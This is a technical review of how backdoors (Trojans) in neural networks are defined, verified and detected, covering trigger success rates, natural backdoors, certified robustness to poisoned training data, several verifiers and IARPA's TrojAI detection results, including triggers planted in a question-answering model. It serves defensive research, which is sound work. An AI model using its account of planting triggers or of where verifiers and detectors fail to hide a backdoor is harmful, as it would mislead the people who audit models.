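People who use a network can rarely check how it was made. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) notes that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or nothing of the training data. The report covers a research programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme defined a Trojan, its word for a backdoor, as a deliberate alteration of the model. A verifier has only the weights to work with, so the formal definitions describe what the network does rather than what anyone intended.

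### Stamping, triggers and success rate

In Pham and Sun's definition, a trigger S is a small image with h rows and w columns. Stamping writes it over part of a larger image x, with its top-left corner at row r and column q. The stamped image x_S has the pixels

x_S[i, j] = S[i − r, j − q] if r ≤ i < r + h and q ≤ j < q + w,
x_S[i, j] = x[i, j] otherwise.

For colour images, the same rule applies to each colour channel. The trigger completely replaces the pixels underneath it and has the same content and position in every image.

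The success rate of a trigger for a target class t is the share of images that the classifier f moves into t after stamping, among those that are not in t already. If 9,000 test images are outside class 7 and the trigger sends 8,100 of them there, its success rate is 90%. A classifier is backdoor-free for a given shape and a threshold θ if

for every trigger S of that shape, every position and every target class t: P(f(x_S) = t | f(x) ≠ t) < θ.

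The probability is over images x drawn at random from a stated population, such as a test set. A 3 by 3 greyscale trigger on a 28 by 28 image has 676 possible positions and 256⁹ (about 5 × 10²¹) possible pixel patterns, and there are ten target classes, so nobody can try every combination.

Pham and Sun set θ below 100% because real attacks rarely work on every image. A lower θ gives a stronger guarantee, but fewer networks satisfy it. With θ = 80%, a network can satisfy the property even if a trigger works on three out of four images, which would be too many for a face-recognition lock.

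Whether a check finds a backdoor also depends on which images it covers. Pham and Sun mention attacks in which the trigger works on only one class. For example, it makes the network classify Bob as Alice but has no such effect on anyone else. With ten equally common classes, such a trigger works on only a ninth of the images outside the target class, a success rate of 11%, so a check on all those images together misses it. To rule it out, one has to repeat the check on Bob's images alone.

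Proving that a classifier has no backdoor trigger of one shape does not, in general, rule out smaller triggers contained in that shape. Pham and Sun state otherwise when they suggest covering an irregular trigger with a square large enough to contain it. Suppose an input has three bits, c, q and p, and in all natural inputs q equals c and p is 0. The classifier gives the target class when q = c and p = 1. Setting p to 1 is then a trigger that works on every natural input. A larger trigger that covers both q and p must also fix q, so it works on only half of the natural inputs. The classifier is therefore backdoor-free at θ = 60% for the larger shape but not for the smaller one. On handwritten digits this seldom matters, because the corners are almost always black and a larger trigger can copy the black pixels.

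### Three versions of the property

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) starts from a finite set T of test images that the network classifies correctly. A trigger counts as successful if it fails to produce the target class on at most k of these images, which sets a minimum success rate θ on T. With 16 images and k = 3, a trigger has to work on at least 13 of them, so θ is 13/16, or about 81%.

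The set T may contain images that already belong to the target class, which makes the definition fail when k is large. Suppose k = 15, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments on digits, so that one success in 16 is enough. If we choose any image in T, make its own class the target, and stamp it with a copy of its own pixels, the image doesn't change and the network still classifies it correctly, yet the stamp counts as a successful trigger. Under the literal definition, no classifier would pass. Excluding images already in the target class avoids this.

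Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, drops success rates altogether. Here the trigger τ assigns values from a finite list G to a given set of input coordinates, and it must work on every input in a region A:

there is a τ such that for all x in A: f(x with τ written over it) = t.

| | Pham and Sun | Sun and colleagues | Wurm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs considered | a test set, sampled at random | a finite set of correctly classified images | every input in a region |
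| The trigger must work on | a share of at least θ | all but k | all |
| Position of the trigger | any | any | given |
| Inputs already in the target class | excluded in the experiments | allowed | allowed |

Wurm describes Pham and Sun's problem as essentially the same, but a network can have a backdoor under one definition and not under the other. Under Wurm's definition, a network has no backdoor if every trigger fails on at least one input in A. If A contains all possible combinations of pixel values, nearly all of them look like random noise, and a planted trigger that works on 99% of photographs may well fail on one of these. The network would then count as free of backdoors. Wurm needs the version without percentages to determine how hard the problem is in principle, but it gives users a weak guarantee unless A is small enough to contain only realistic inputs.

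### Why the order of the quantifiers matters

All three versions require one trigger that works on many inputs, which is different from each input having some trigger that works on it. In a two-bit example, the input consists of a content bit c, which stands for the picture, and a patch bit p, which the attacker can overwrite. The classifier gives the target class exactly when p = c. The attacker can therefore get the target class on any input by setting p to match c, but no single value of p works for both values of c.

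| Input (c, p) | Original class | After writing p = 0 | After writing p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | target | target | other |
| (0, 1) | other | target | other |
| (1, 0) | other | other | target |
| (1, 1) | target | other | target |

An attacker who sees the content can put every input into the target class by copying c into p. But an attacker who must choose the trigger in advance can write only 0 or 1, and each choice moves just one of the two inputs that were outside the target class. So for every x there is a τ that works, but no single τ works for all x. Both triggers have a success rate of 50%, so the classifier is backdoor-free for any θ above 50%.

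The gap between what an attacker can do with a different patch for each input and with one fixed trigger can be arbitrarily wide. For example, suppose the content and the patch have ten bits each, and the network assigns an input to the target class exactly when the two are equal. An attacker who chooses the patch after seeing the content can push every input into the target class, but any fixed trigger works on only one input in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

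If one trigger works on all inputs, then every input has a trigger that works on it. So a proof that no patch can change the class of any input would also prove the absence of backdoors, but hardly any useful network would satisfy such a strong requirement. Failing it is no more evidence of a backdoor than failing local robustness is.

### Triggers that depend on the input

Attackers do not have to use the same pattern every time. The classifier in the two-bit example is safe if the trigger must be fixed, but if the definition allows the trigger's content to depend on the input, "copy c into p" is a trigger that works every time. If every such rule is allowed, the order of the quantifiers no longer matters, because a rule can pick the best patch for each input. Absence of backdoors is then the same as robustness against patches.

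Pham and Sun therefore exclude input-specific triggers in general, and remark that nobody has yet clearly defined what their absence would mean. Some can still be brought in by fixing the rule beforehand. One example is blending, which Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write for each pixel as

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ,

where δ is the trigger's value for that pixel and m lies between 0 and 1. With m = 1 this is stamping, and with m = 0.2 it is a faint overlay. The formula is linear in x and δ, so a verifier can handle it if m is known. A trigger that imitates a reflection in a window is much harder to express, because the rule would have to know where in the picture a reflection belongs.

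Pham and Sun play down the danger of input-specific triggers, noting that they are often less effective and that the published reflection attack is hard to reproduce. But Tao and colleagues found an effective one, a fixed rule that computes a patch and its location from each image. The patch covers about 6% of the picture and makes a normally trained network classify all the cats they tested as birds. A proof about fixed patches does not cover this kind of trigger. The evidence for most ordinary defences has the same gap, since Abad and colleagues found that researchers usually evaluate them on simple, visible patches and rarely on inconspicuous triggers.

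### Constant classifiers and patches that carry real evidence

Suppose a classifier assigns every image to the target class. Any trigger pattern then has a 100% success rate, although it changes no predictions. If the success rate counts only images that the classifier places outside the target class without the trigger, it is zero divided by zero. Pham and Sun encountered this problem when some of the networks they had tried to poison assigned every image to the target class, and they treated those attacks as failures. It is natural to define the success rate as zero when a trigger changes no predictions. The constant classifier is then backdoor-free, just as it is fair and locally robust.

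The exclusion also changes the rate for less extreme classifiers. If a network already assigns 60% of images to the target class and a trigger moves a quarter of the rest, the literal rate is 70% and the corrected rate is 25%. The difference is small with ten equally common classes, where a corrected rate of 80% corresponds to a literal rate of 82%.

A harder problem arises when the patch changes the correct answer. If it covers the original digit and shows a 7, every image should be classified as a 7, and a perfect classifier would fail the check. Tao and colleagues deal with both problems by requiring that the network have high accuracy, which excludes constant classifiers, and that a person still see the original class after the trigger is added. The second requirement captures what people mean by a backdoor, but no verifier can check it, because it concerns human perception.

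Limiting the size of the trigger is a practical substitute. A 3 by 3 pixel patch covers about 1% of a 28 by 28 image and cannot turn the digit 3 into a 7. But the right limit depends on the task. A network that inspects photographs of car parts for scratches ought to react to a tiny mark. An accurate one therefore has a "trigger" for the class "defective", and only triggers for the class "faultless" would be a concern.

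The boundary can be blurry in text models. Tao and colleagues could change a normally trained model's verdict on a film review from negative to positive by inserting the words "compelling refreshing refreshing". These are words of praise, so they are some evidence of a good review, though no reader would be misled by them. Inserting the single word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test samples from positive to negative. The word doesn't describe a film's quality, but it appears in the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

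### Triggers that nobody planted

A network can have a backdoor that nobody planted. Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models for images, text and other data and found at least one such natural backdoor in each, 315 in total. In VGG16, a standard network for classifying photographs, a patch of roughly 22 by 22 pixels made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger in another network. The total of 315 includes image filters and triggers that work on only one class, so it overstates how many networks would fail a check for small patches. But the VGG16 patch alone violates the definition for any ordinary θ.

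Even very small networks can have this problem. Pham and Sun found triggers for two target classes, at θ = 80%, in a cleanly trained digit classifier with three hidden layers of ten neurons. They suspect a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a network on most of its inputs.

Tao and colleagues trace most natural backdoors to the composition of the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grass because its training photographs show them together, and conclude that such shortcuts make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. Wurm offers another explanation for reported triggers that match no planted one. Search methods often treat pixel values as continuous, so they may return values that no real image can contain. That may explain some false alarms, but it seems unlikely to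 explain a patch that works on nearly 47,000 photographs.

Backdoor-freeness is thus a property of behaviour, so a network can violate it even if nobody planted anything. There are good reasons to leave a network's history out of the definition, even though the word "backdoor" suggests that somebody built it.

A definition of a backdoor that covered only planted triggers would leave out natural ones, which an attacker can exploit just as easily and without access to the training data. It would also leave out the other triggers that work on a poisoned network. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes how anyone with access to a poisoned classifier can construct such triggers without knowing the original. Sun and colleagues also found working triggers that differed from the planted one in content and sometimes in position.

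The absence of a backdoor might also be impossible to check. Wurm cites a proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test distinguishes the network from an honestly trained one. The weights do at least determine how a given patch affects the network's output on a given set of images.

The behavioural definition is the right one for somebody who has to decide whether to use a network, but its verdict is of little use to an investigator. Finding a trigger does not show that the supplier cheated. Nor does a proof that there is none clear the supplier, because a planted trigger may have a different shape or a success rate just below θ. As with fairness, a yes-or-no verdict will also not separate good networks from bad ones if most large image classifiers fail. Reporting the highest success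 rate that any trigger of the given shape can reach would be more informative.

### Certified robustness to poisoned training data

Another line of work also promises provable protection against backdoors, but proves something different. It considers the training process as well as the network. Let A be a training algorithm and A(D) the classifier that it produces from the training set D. As *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) defines it, the procedure is (R, ρ)-robust at a training set D and a test input x if

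for all D′ and x′: d(D, D′) ≤ R and d(x, x′) ≤ ρ imply A(D′)(x′) = A(D)(x).

The first distance might be the number of training examples that an attacker adds or removes, and the second might be the size of the change to the test image. The user does not need clean data to benefit. If an attacker has made at most R changes to D, the clean version is within distance R of D, so the certificate guarantees that the answer is the same as clean training would have given.

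Such a certificate covers a range of possible training sets and usually one prediction, whereas backdoor-freeness concerns one finished network and many inputs. It also requires the training data and control over training, so someone who has only downloaded the weights cannot obtain one. Still, if certificates cover 70% of the test images outside the target class, no trigger that stays within ρ can change the predictions on more than the other 30%. This guarantee has limited practical value because patches tend to be large changes by this measure.

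*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) was the first step toward such certification. Randomized smoothing replaces a function with a majority vote over its outputs on many noisy copies of the input. The paper applies this to training and prediction together, treated as a single function.

1. Change each pixel and label of the training set at random with a probability of 10%, and train a classifier on the result. Repeat this 10,000 times.
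2. Add the same kind of noise to the test image for each classifier, and let the classifiers vote.
3. From the share of votes for the winning class, calculate how many pixels and labels an attacker could change without altering the result.

The result was a guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that 36% of the test images are classified correctly when an attacker changes at most two values. The experiment used only the digits 1 and 7, in pure black and white, with 100 training images and a two-layer network. The limit of two applies to all changes to the training images, the labels and the test image combined. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even a one-pixel trigger on a single relabelled training image, which takes three changes: the pixel, the label and the same pixel in the test image. Wang and colleagues themselves called the effectiveness limited. According to the survey *Backdoor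 Learning* (2020), Weber and colleagues later confirmed that applying smoothing directly gives weak guarantees, and strengthened the guarantees by choosing the noise differently.

The 2026 paper adds randomness to training and prediction separately and combines the two guarantees with tools from differential privacy. This theory limits how far a few records can shift the output of a randomised algorithm. If a class has probability p on the given data, then on any data within the permitted distance it still has a probability of at least

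e^(−ε)(p − δ(ε)),

where ε can be any number and δ(ε) depends on the algorithm. With two classes, the prediction is safe if this exceeds one half for some ε.

In the simplest case, the training data are split into 100 parts, each part trains its own model, and the models vote. One changed example affects only one model, so R changes give δ(0) = R/100. If 80 models vote for the winning class, the prediction is safe as long as 0.8 − R/100 stays above 0.5, which means up to 29 examples can be changed in any way. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the test image, and that the winning class still gets 80% of the votes. Without poisoning, the prediction is then safe against changes to the image of up to 0.84σ in Euclidean distance. With ten poisoned examples, that falls to about 0.62σ.

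The method gives certificates for the full ten-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, far beyond the 2020 experiment. It still has to train many models when training is random, and the noise lowers accuracy. It also allows only small changes to the test image. One MNIST experiment allows a distance of 0.2. If pixels run from 0 to 1, adding a white 3 by 3 square to a black background changes the image by a distance of 3, which is fifteen times as large.

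Some methods certify more than single predictions. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and Baader (2024) bound all the weights that training could produce from any permitted version of the data. From these bounds they derive an upper limit on a backdoor's success rate. This result is closer to backdoor-freeness than the others. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes such certificates as sound but potentially incomplete, so they can be too pessimistic.

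*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the attack, every training step and the evaluation on a whole test set into one optimisation problem. The solver finds the worst possible attack, but this takes a lot of computation. For a linear model with 100 training points, it could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when at most five labels were flipped. In the same experiments, the older, approximate methods guaranteed an accuracy of 0%. The exact guarantee also assumes fixed initial weights and a fixed order of the training data, so it applies to only one training run.

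## How the absence of a trigger is checked

Someone who has only the finished network has to rule out every possible trigger, and there are far too many to try one by one. It is much easier to take particular images and prove that no trigger patch works on them. If this is proved for enough images, no single patch can work often.

### A sufficient condition from patch robustness

The check uses a fixed patch position and a target class t, and covers only images that the network does not already classify as t. An image is resistant if no patch content at that position makes the network classify it as t, and r is the share of these images that are resistant.

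1. Whatever trigger an attacker chooses, it fails on every resistant image.
2. It therefore works on at most a share 1 − r of the images.
3. If r > 1 − θ, that share is below θ, so no trigger at this position reaches the success rate θ.

Repeating this for every position and target class proves that the network is backdoor-free for patches of that shape. With θ = 90% and 9,000 test images outside the target class, 901 resistant images are enough, and they can be different images at different positions. Each check involves one copy of the network and one image, with every pixel fixed except the nine under the patch, so an ordinary local robustness verifier can do it. If the test set is the population, the result is a proof and needs no statistics.

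*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that some backdoors work like universal adversarial perturbations, and that a model with certified robustness to adversarial examples is also safe from those backdoors. The certificate has to cover the kind of change the attacker makes, so it does not help, for example, against a physical backdoor, where the trigger is an object in the scene.

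The converse of the condition is false. The two-bit classifier that gives the target class exactly when p = c is a counterexample. Each of the two inputs outside the target class has a patch that moves it into that class, so r = 0 and the condition gives an upper bound of only 100% on the success rate. Yet no fixed trigger succeeds more than 50% of the time. The bound is loose because the condition lets the attacker choose a new patch for every image. A tighter method has to consider several images together.

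### Several images and one shared patch

Pham and Sun draw K images at random and try to prove that no trigger works on all of them. If a trigger with a success rate of at least θ exists, it works on all K images with a probability of at least θᴷ, so the probability that a random set has no common trigger is at most 1 − θᴷ. If this probability is shown to be higher than 1 − θᴷ, no such trigger exists.

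For K = 1 this is essentially the condition from patch robustness, except that an image must now resist patches at all positions. Larger sets can rule out lower success rates. In the two-bit example, two random inputs from outside the target class have different content bits half the time, and then no trigger works on both. Since one half exceeds 1 − θ² for every θ above 71%, checking pairs rules out success rates above 71%, which checking single inputs cannot do. With K = 5 the probability of having no common trigger rises to 15/16, which rules out success rates above 57%. This bound approaches the true value of 50% as K grows.

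To check one set of K images, Pham and Sun's algorithm goes through every position of the patch.

1. It creates one variable between 0 and 1 for each pixel of the patch. All K images share these variables, and each image keeps its own values for the remaining pixels.
2. For each image, it bounds the network with DeepPoly, a form of bound propagation that encloses every neuron between two linear expressions in the neurons of the previous layer. It adds the requirement that the target class has the highest score.
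3. If the target's highest possible score on some image is below another class's lowest possible score, no trigger at this position works on that image. The algorithm moves on to the next position.
4. Otherwise, it passes the constraints for all K images to a solver together. If they have no common solution, no trigger at this position works on the whole set.
5. If the solver does find pixel values, the algorithm runs the real network on them, because the bounds are approximate and the trigger may be a false alarm. In that case, it searches for a real trigger by numerical optimisation, reducing the total amount by which the target class falls short on the K images.

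The shared variables matter in step 4. Suppose one image is assigned to the target class only if a certain patch pixel is above 0.6, and another only if the same pixel is below 0.4. An attacker can succeed on either image alone, but no single patch works on both, so the joint constraints have no solution.

The algorithm returns "safe" if it has excluded a trigger at every position, "unsafe" if it has found a trigger that works on all K images, and "unknown" otherwise. A "safe" result proves that no trigger works on all of these K images, because DeepPoly's bounds contain every output the network can produce.

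### From sets of images to a success rate

To estimate how often random sets are safe, Pham and Sun use a sequential test, which decides after each round whether to stop or draw another set. After n rounds, z of them safe, it computes the ratio

p₁ᶻ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ / (p₀ᶻ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ), where p₀ = 1 − θᴷ + δ and p₁ = 1 − θᴷ − δ.

The test compares how likely the results are if the safe share is δ above the critical value 1 − θᴷ and if it is δ below. It accepts the network as safe when the ratio of the second likelihood to the first falls to β/(1 − α) or less, and returns "unknown" when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α. Here α and β are the error rates that the user tolerates. If a round produces a trigger, the algorithm measures its success rate on the whole test set and returns "unsafe" if the rate is at least θ.

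Pham and Sun's example uses K = 5, θ = 0.9 and α = β = δ = 0.01. The critical value is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.40951, so p₀ = 0.41951 and p₁ = 0.39951. Each safe round multiplies the ratio by p₁/p₀ ≈ 0.952, and the ratio has to fall to 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101. That takes 95 safe rounds in a row, which is how many the test needed for target class 0 on a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. Class 2 took 188 rounds, and the formula implies that 133 of them (71%) were safe.

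The test is far more cautious than it needs to be. If a trigger with a 90% success rate existed, the probability of six safe rounds in a row would be at most 0.40951⁶, or 0.5%, so a test with six rounds fixed in advance would keep the error below 1%. The sequential test needs 95 rounds, even if all of them are safe, because it is designed to distinguish a safe share of 42% from one of 40%. A run of 95 safe rounds also justifies a stronger conclusion than Pham and Sun draw, because even a trigger that worked on only 55% of the images would allow such a run less than 1% of the time.

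The next table gives the round counts calculated from the formulas for their four settings, and the running times they measured on two ReLU networks. Both round counts assume that every round is safe.

| K | θ | Critical safe share | Rounds, sequential test | Rounds, number fixed in advance | Time, 3 layers of 10 neurons | Time, 5 layers of 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 41% | 95 | 6 | 32 min | 5 h 42 min |
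| 10 | 90% | 65% | 150 | 11 | 47 min | 8 h 14 min |
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 155 | 12 | 56 min | 9 h 12 min |
| 10 | 80% | 89% | 206 | 41 | 69 min | 10 h (limit) |

A fixed test would need more rounds if some were inconclusive, but even for class 2 a few dozen would probably do.

Every round of this procedure uses a proof, but a "safe" verdict is only statistical evidence about the images in the test set. At the chosen settings, each verdict has roughly a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance of at least one error across ten target classes may be as high as 10%. The procedure would also miss a trigger that works only on a kind of image missing from the test set, such as digits on coloured paper.

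### What Pham and Sun found

Pham and Sun's largest experiment used 51 networks trained on clean images of handwritten digits. Forty-five were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each. The other six included three convolutional networks and one with three layers of 1,024 neurons. For each network and each of the ten target classes, Pham and Sun took the first 100 test images and dropped those that the network misclassified or already placed in the target class. They then tried to prove that no single 3 by 3 trigger worked on all the remaining images. They succeeded in 455 of 510 tasks, or 89%, including some on each of the six larger networks.

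This is a single round with a very large K, so it provides little information about success rates. The set counts as safe if no trigger works on every image in it. A trigger that works on 99% of images would still fail on at least one of 90 images about 60% of the time, and the network could then pass.

Checking the small networks took between 14 seconds and almost six hours each. Those with tanh activations took about ten times as long as the others, because their bounds are looser and more cases remained unresolved. The network with 1,024 neurons per layer took almost four hours, and the three convolutional networks took between two and just over three hours each.

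The full procedure with the sequential test takes so much computation that Pham and Sun applied it to only six small networks. At K = 5 and θ = 0.9, it returned "safe" for 39 of the 40 combinations of network and target class with ReLU or sigmoid activations. Lowering θ to 0.8 or raising K to 10 generally led to more timeouts. The larger of the two tanh networks timed out after ten hours at every setting.

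The smaller network, Tanh_3_10, is the clean one with two natural triggers, for classes 2 and 5. Pham and Sun measured the triggers' success rates on the whole test set, so these rates are not statistical estimates.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on poisoned data and recovered a trigger from 33 of them, in an average of 50 seconds. Each recovered trigger was exactly the white square they had planted. In the other 12 networks, the training had not produced a working backdoor, so the search never started. They searched using images on which they knew the planted trigger worked, and an auditor would not have that knowledge. This may not matter much, because a trigger with a success rate of 80% works on all of five random images a third of the time, so an auditor who draws a few such sets should find a suitable one.

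### VPN, where a timeout counts as a proof

Sun and colleagues wanted to use existing verifiers without modification, so their tool, VPN, checks one image at a time. It repeats the check for each image x in the test set T, each position and each class. A trigger counts as successful if it fails on at most k images in T.

1. It asks the verifier for patch values that put x into the class.
2. If the verifier proves that none exist, this combination has failed.
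3. If the verifier returns values, VPN stamps them on all images in T. If at most k images miss the class, it reports a trigger.
4. Otherwise, it forbids exactly these values and asks again, until it reaches a time limit.

An image counts as immune if no trigger works on it for any combination of position and class. After finding k + 1 immune images, VPN reports that the network is free of poisoning. This reasoning is valid because a successful trigger fails on at most k images, so it must work on at least one of any k + 1.

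Step 4 breaks this logic because forbidding one set of values at a time would take an astronomical number of rounds, or never end if the verifier treats pixels as continuous. If at least one patch can move x into the class, the loop will in practice run until the time limit. VPN then returns "invalid", as it does when the verifier has proved that no patch exists. It counts both results towards immunity, so it would declare the network free of poisoning even if every search ran out of time.

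VPN also tries the class x already belongs to, and a vast number of patch values normally leave x there. The search can hardly ever end in a proof for that class, so a verdict of "free of poisoning" would practically always depend on a timeout. The method could be repaired by accepting only real proofs and checking each target class on images outside it. It would then declare a network safe once more than k images keep their class under every patch, which is the sufficient condition from patch robustness applied to a finite set.

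In the experiments on handwritten digits, with 16 images and k = 15, VPN stopped as soon as the verifier returned values that worked on a single image. These runs show that a verifier can find triggers, but they did not test whether it can prove a trigger's absence. The evidence for each trigger found is its success rate, which was measured afterwards.

By that standard, the search worked well. VPN searched two networks with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons, whose training data contained a planted white square. Using the verifier Marabou, it found triggers that worked on 95% to 97% of test images, compared with about 99% for the planted square. This success rate is remarkable because the trigger values were computed for only one image.

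Sun and colleagues then tried these triggers on two larger convolutional networks trained on the same poisoned data, and the triggers worked on 40% to 81% of images. A different verifier took 85 minutes to find a trigger for a German traffic-sign network with about 140,000 parameters. That trigger worked on just over 30% of images in this network and on 60% in a network more than three times as large.

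For networks that are too big for a verifier, "VPN: Verification of Poisoning in Neural Networks" proposes training a small network on the same data, searching it for a trigger, and testing any trigger found on the big network. This requires the training data, and a proof that the small network has no trigger does not carry over to the big one. On cleanly trained digit networks, VPN found a trigger that worked on 57% of images for one network and 68% for another. Triggers from these clean networks did not transfer to the convolutional ones.

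### Universal perturbations, the nearest active field

There seems to be no direct successor to Pham and Sun's verifier. Wurm's September 2026 review of formal work on backdoors lists no other verification procedure. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors hidden in a network's structure, formal verification can prove that a backdoor is absent within a bounded domain but does not scale to large models with many branches. The survey also frames the question as whether an input almost identical to a clean one can activate the hidden branch, which is closer to local robustness than to backdoor-freeness.

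Progress has come instead from verifiers for universal adversarial perturbations. In this problem, the attacker adds the same small change δ to every image, altering no pixel by more than ε, and succeeds on each image that the network then misclassifies. A trigger completely overwrites a few pixels rather than faintly changing the whole image, but the two problems have the same logical structure because in both, one choice by the attacker has to work on many images.

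In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) pointed out that certificates for single images are loose when the same perturbation is applied to every image, because they allow a different one for each. They developed a certificate for a shared perturbation and used a random batch to derive error bounds for the whole population. They also used the results to identify the target classes of backdoors. However, their method links the copies of the network only at the input.

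Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, tune the bounds for all images together. Suppose that for each image i, a verifier has found a linear lower bound on the margin of the correct class, Lᵢ·δ + aᵢ. A common perturbation has to make all the margins negative at once. Choose weights λᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1. If the weighted average of the bounds is positive for every permitted δ, at least one margin is always positive, so no common perturbation exists. The lowest value of this average has a simple formula:

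t = Σ λᵢaᵢ − ε‖Σ λᵢLᵢ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

For example, let δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and let the two margins be 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ. An attacker can make either margin negative, but not both, because δ cancels when they are weighted equally and their average is always 0.5. The solver in Pham and Sun's step 4 implicitly finds such weights, but its linear bounds are fixed. Banerjee and Singh adjust the bounds and the weights together, so the bounds become tight where the images conflict. The same calculation should also work for triggers, with the patch pixels in place of δ, because it only requires the images to share the unknown values.

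*Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) adds branch and bound in two ways. The first splits ReLUs across several copies of the network and recomputes t on each piece, which gives tight bounds but multiplies the number of cases. The second splits each copy separately, so each copy gets many more pieces, and uses the results to improve the constants in the linear bounds.

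RABBit then combines what it has proved in a mixed-integer program. A variable zᵢ is 1 if image i keeps its correct class and 0 if the attacker may have changed it. For every set S of images without a common perturbation, the program contains the constraint

Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ ≥ 1.

The smallest possible sum of the zᵢ is the guaranteed minimum number of correct answers under any shared perturbation. For example, if no single perturbation works on more than one of four images, an attacker can succeed on at most 25% of them. This gives an upper limit on the success rate, which is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict at a chosen θ.

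Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit on sets of 50 correctly classified images, with a limit of 50 minutes per set. The table gives the guaranteed accuracy for five of their nine combinations of network and training method. All five use a small convolutional design. DiffAI, SABR and CITRUS are training methods that make networks more robust.

| Data and training | ε | Best tool that treats images separately | Banerjee and Singh's method | RABBit |
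|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1/255 | 62.2% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 5/255 | 55.0% | 51.6% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CITRUS | 2/255 | 79.6% | 78.8% | 83.6% |
| MNIST, standard | 0.07 | 84.2% | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| MNIST, SABR | 0.15 | 60.2% | 45.8% | 63.4% |

For the first network, one shared perturbation can change the class of at most 34.6% of the images. Counting the images that resist every perturbation already gives a limit of 37.8%. Across all nine networks, joint reasoning improved on the best separate tool by only 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points. So for small perturbations, the simple sufficient condition gives limits nearly as tight as joint reasoning does. It may be less useful for patches, since Pham and Sun expect that some patch can usually change the class of a single image, and therefore advise against K = 1.

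Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that RABBit is incomplete and does not scale to networks trained on very large datasets such as ImageNet. SABRE, the later tool by Fukuda and colleagues, targets global robustness instead. A complementary approach is to train networks that are easier to verify. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) introduce CITRUS, which trains networks only against shared perturbations. Resisting these is easier than resisting a separate attack on every image, so the training reduces ordinary accuracy less. They report an accuracy advantage of up to 10.3% over earlier certified training.

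### Searching for triggers without proof

Most tools for detecting backdoors only search for triggers. The success rate of the best trigger found is a lower limit on the highest success rate an attacker can achieve, while a proof gives an upper limit. An effective trigger may therefore still exist when a search fails to find one.

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, is the best-known method of this kind. For each class, it searches for the smallest modification that makes the network assign images in general to that class. Sun and colleagues explain that the method relies on the assumption that a backdoor's target class needs a much smaller modification than the others, so an unusually small one is treated as a warning. This assumption can fail if the planted trigger is large, or if one class in a clean network is naturally easy to reach.

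*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for a patch with a high success rate and only needs to run the model. It starts with a random patch and repeatedly changes one of its pixels, its shape or its location. It keeps every improvement, but early in the search it also keeps many changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck. A single change rarely flips any image's class, so the method replaces the success rate with a smooth approximation that also reflects small improvements.

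Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across a range of attacks, including blended and warped triggers that Pham and Sun's patches do not cover. They search with simulated annealing, which they note is guaranteed to converge. That guarantee applies to very long searches with sufficiently slow cooling, so a finite search that finds nothing does not prove that there is no trigger.

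*CBD* (2023) describes a detector that does not search for the worst case but is guaranteed to raise an alarm if the attack meets certain conditions, chiefly that the trigger keeps working when noise is added. The guarantee does not cover weak triggers, but certified training is more likely to defeat those. If the detector raises no alarm, this rules out some strong backdoors, but not every trigger of a given shape.

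The broadest evidence on empirical detection comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme, in which teams competed to identify poisoned models. Reese and colleagues distinguish two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, used by Neural Cleanse, works backwards from the model to a possible trigger. It takes much more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly as the models grew.

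Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work. Removing a backdoor after finding it was even harder. Reese and colleagues describe removing one completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem, because some of the vulnerability may remain.

One TrojAI experiment looked for a backdoor in the internal features of a question-answering model whose planted trigger was the word "playfully". The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model, which are auxiliary networks that break its internal values into thousands of separate features. They hoped the trigger would activate features that other text did not. In several layers, texts with and without the trigger shared fewer features in the poisoned model than in a clean one. But the same was true of harmless texts compared with each other, so the researchers could not conclude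 that any feature represented the backdoor, even though they knew the trigger in advance.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. A trigger in such a model may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, and the number of possible inputs is enormous.

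## How the three properties differ in logic and in difficulty

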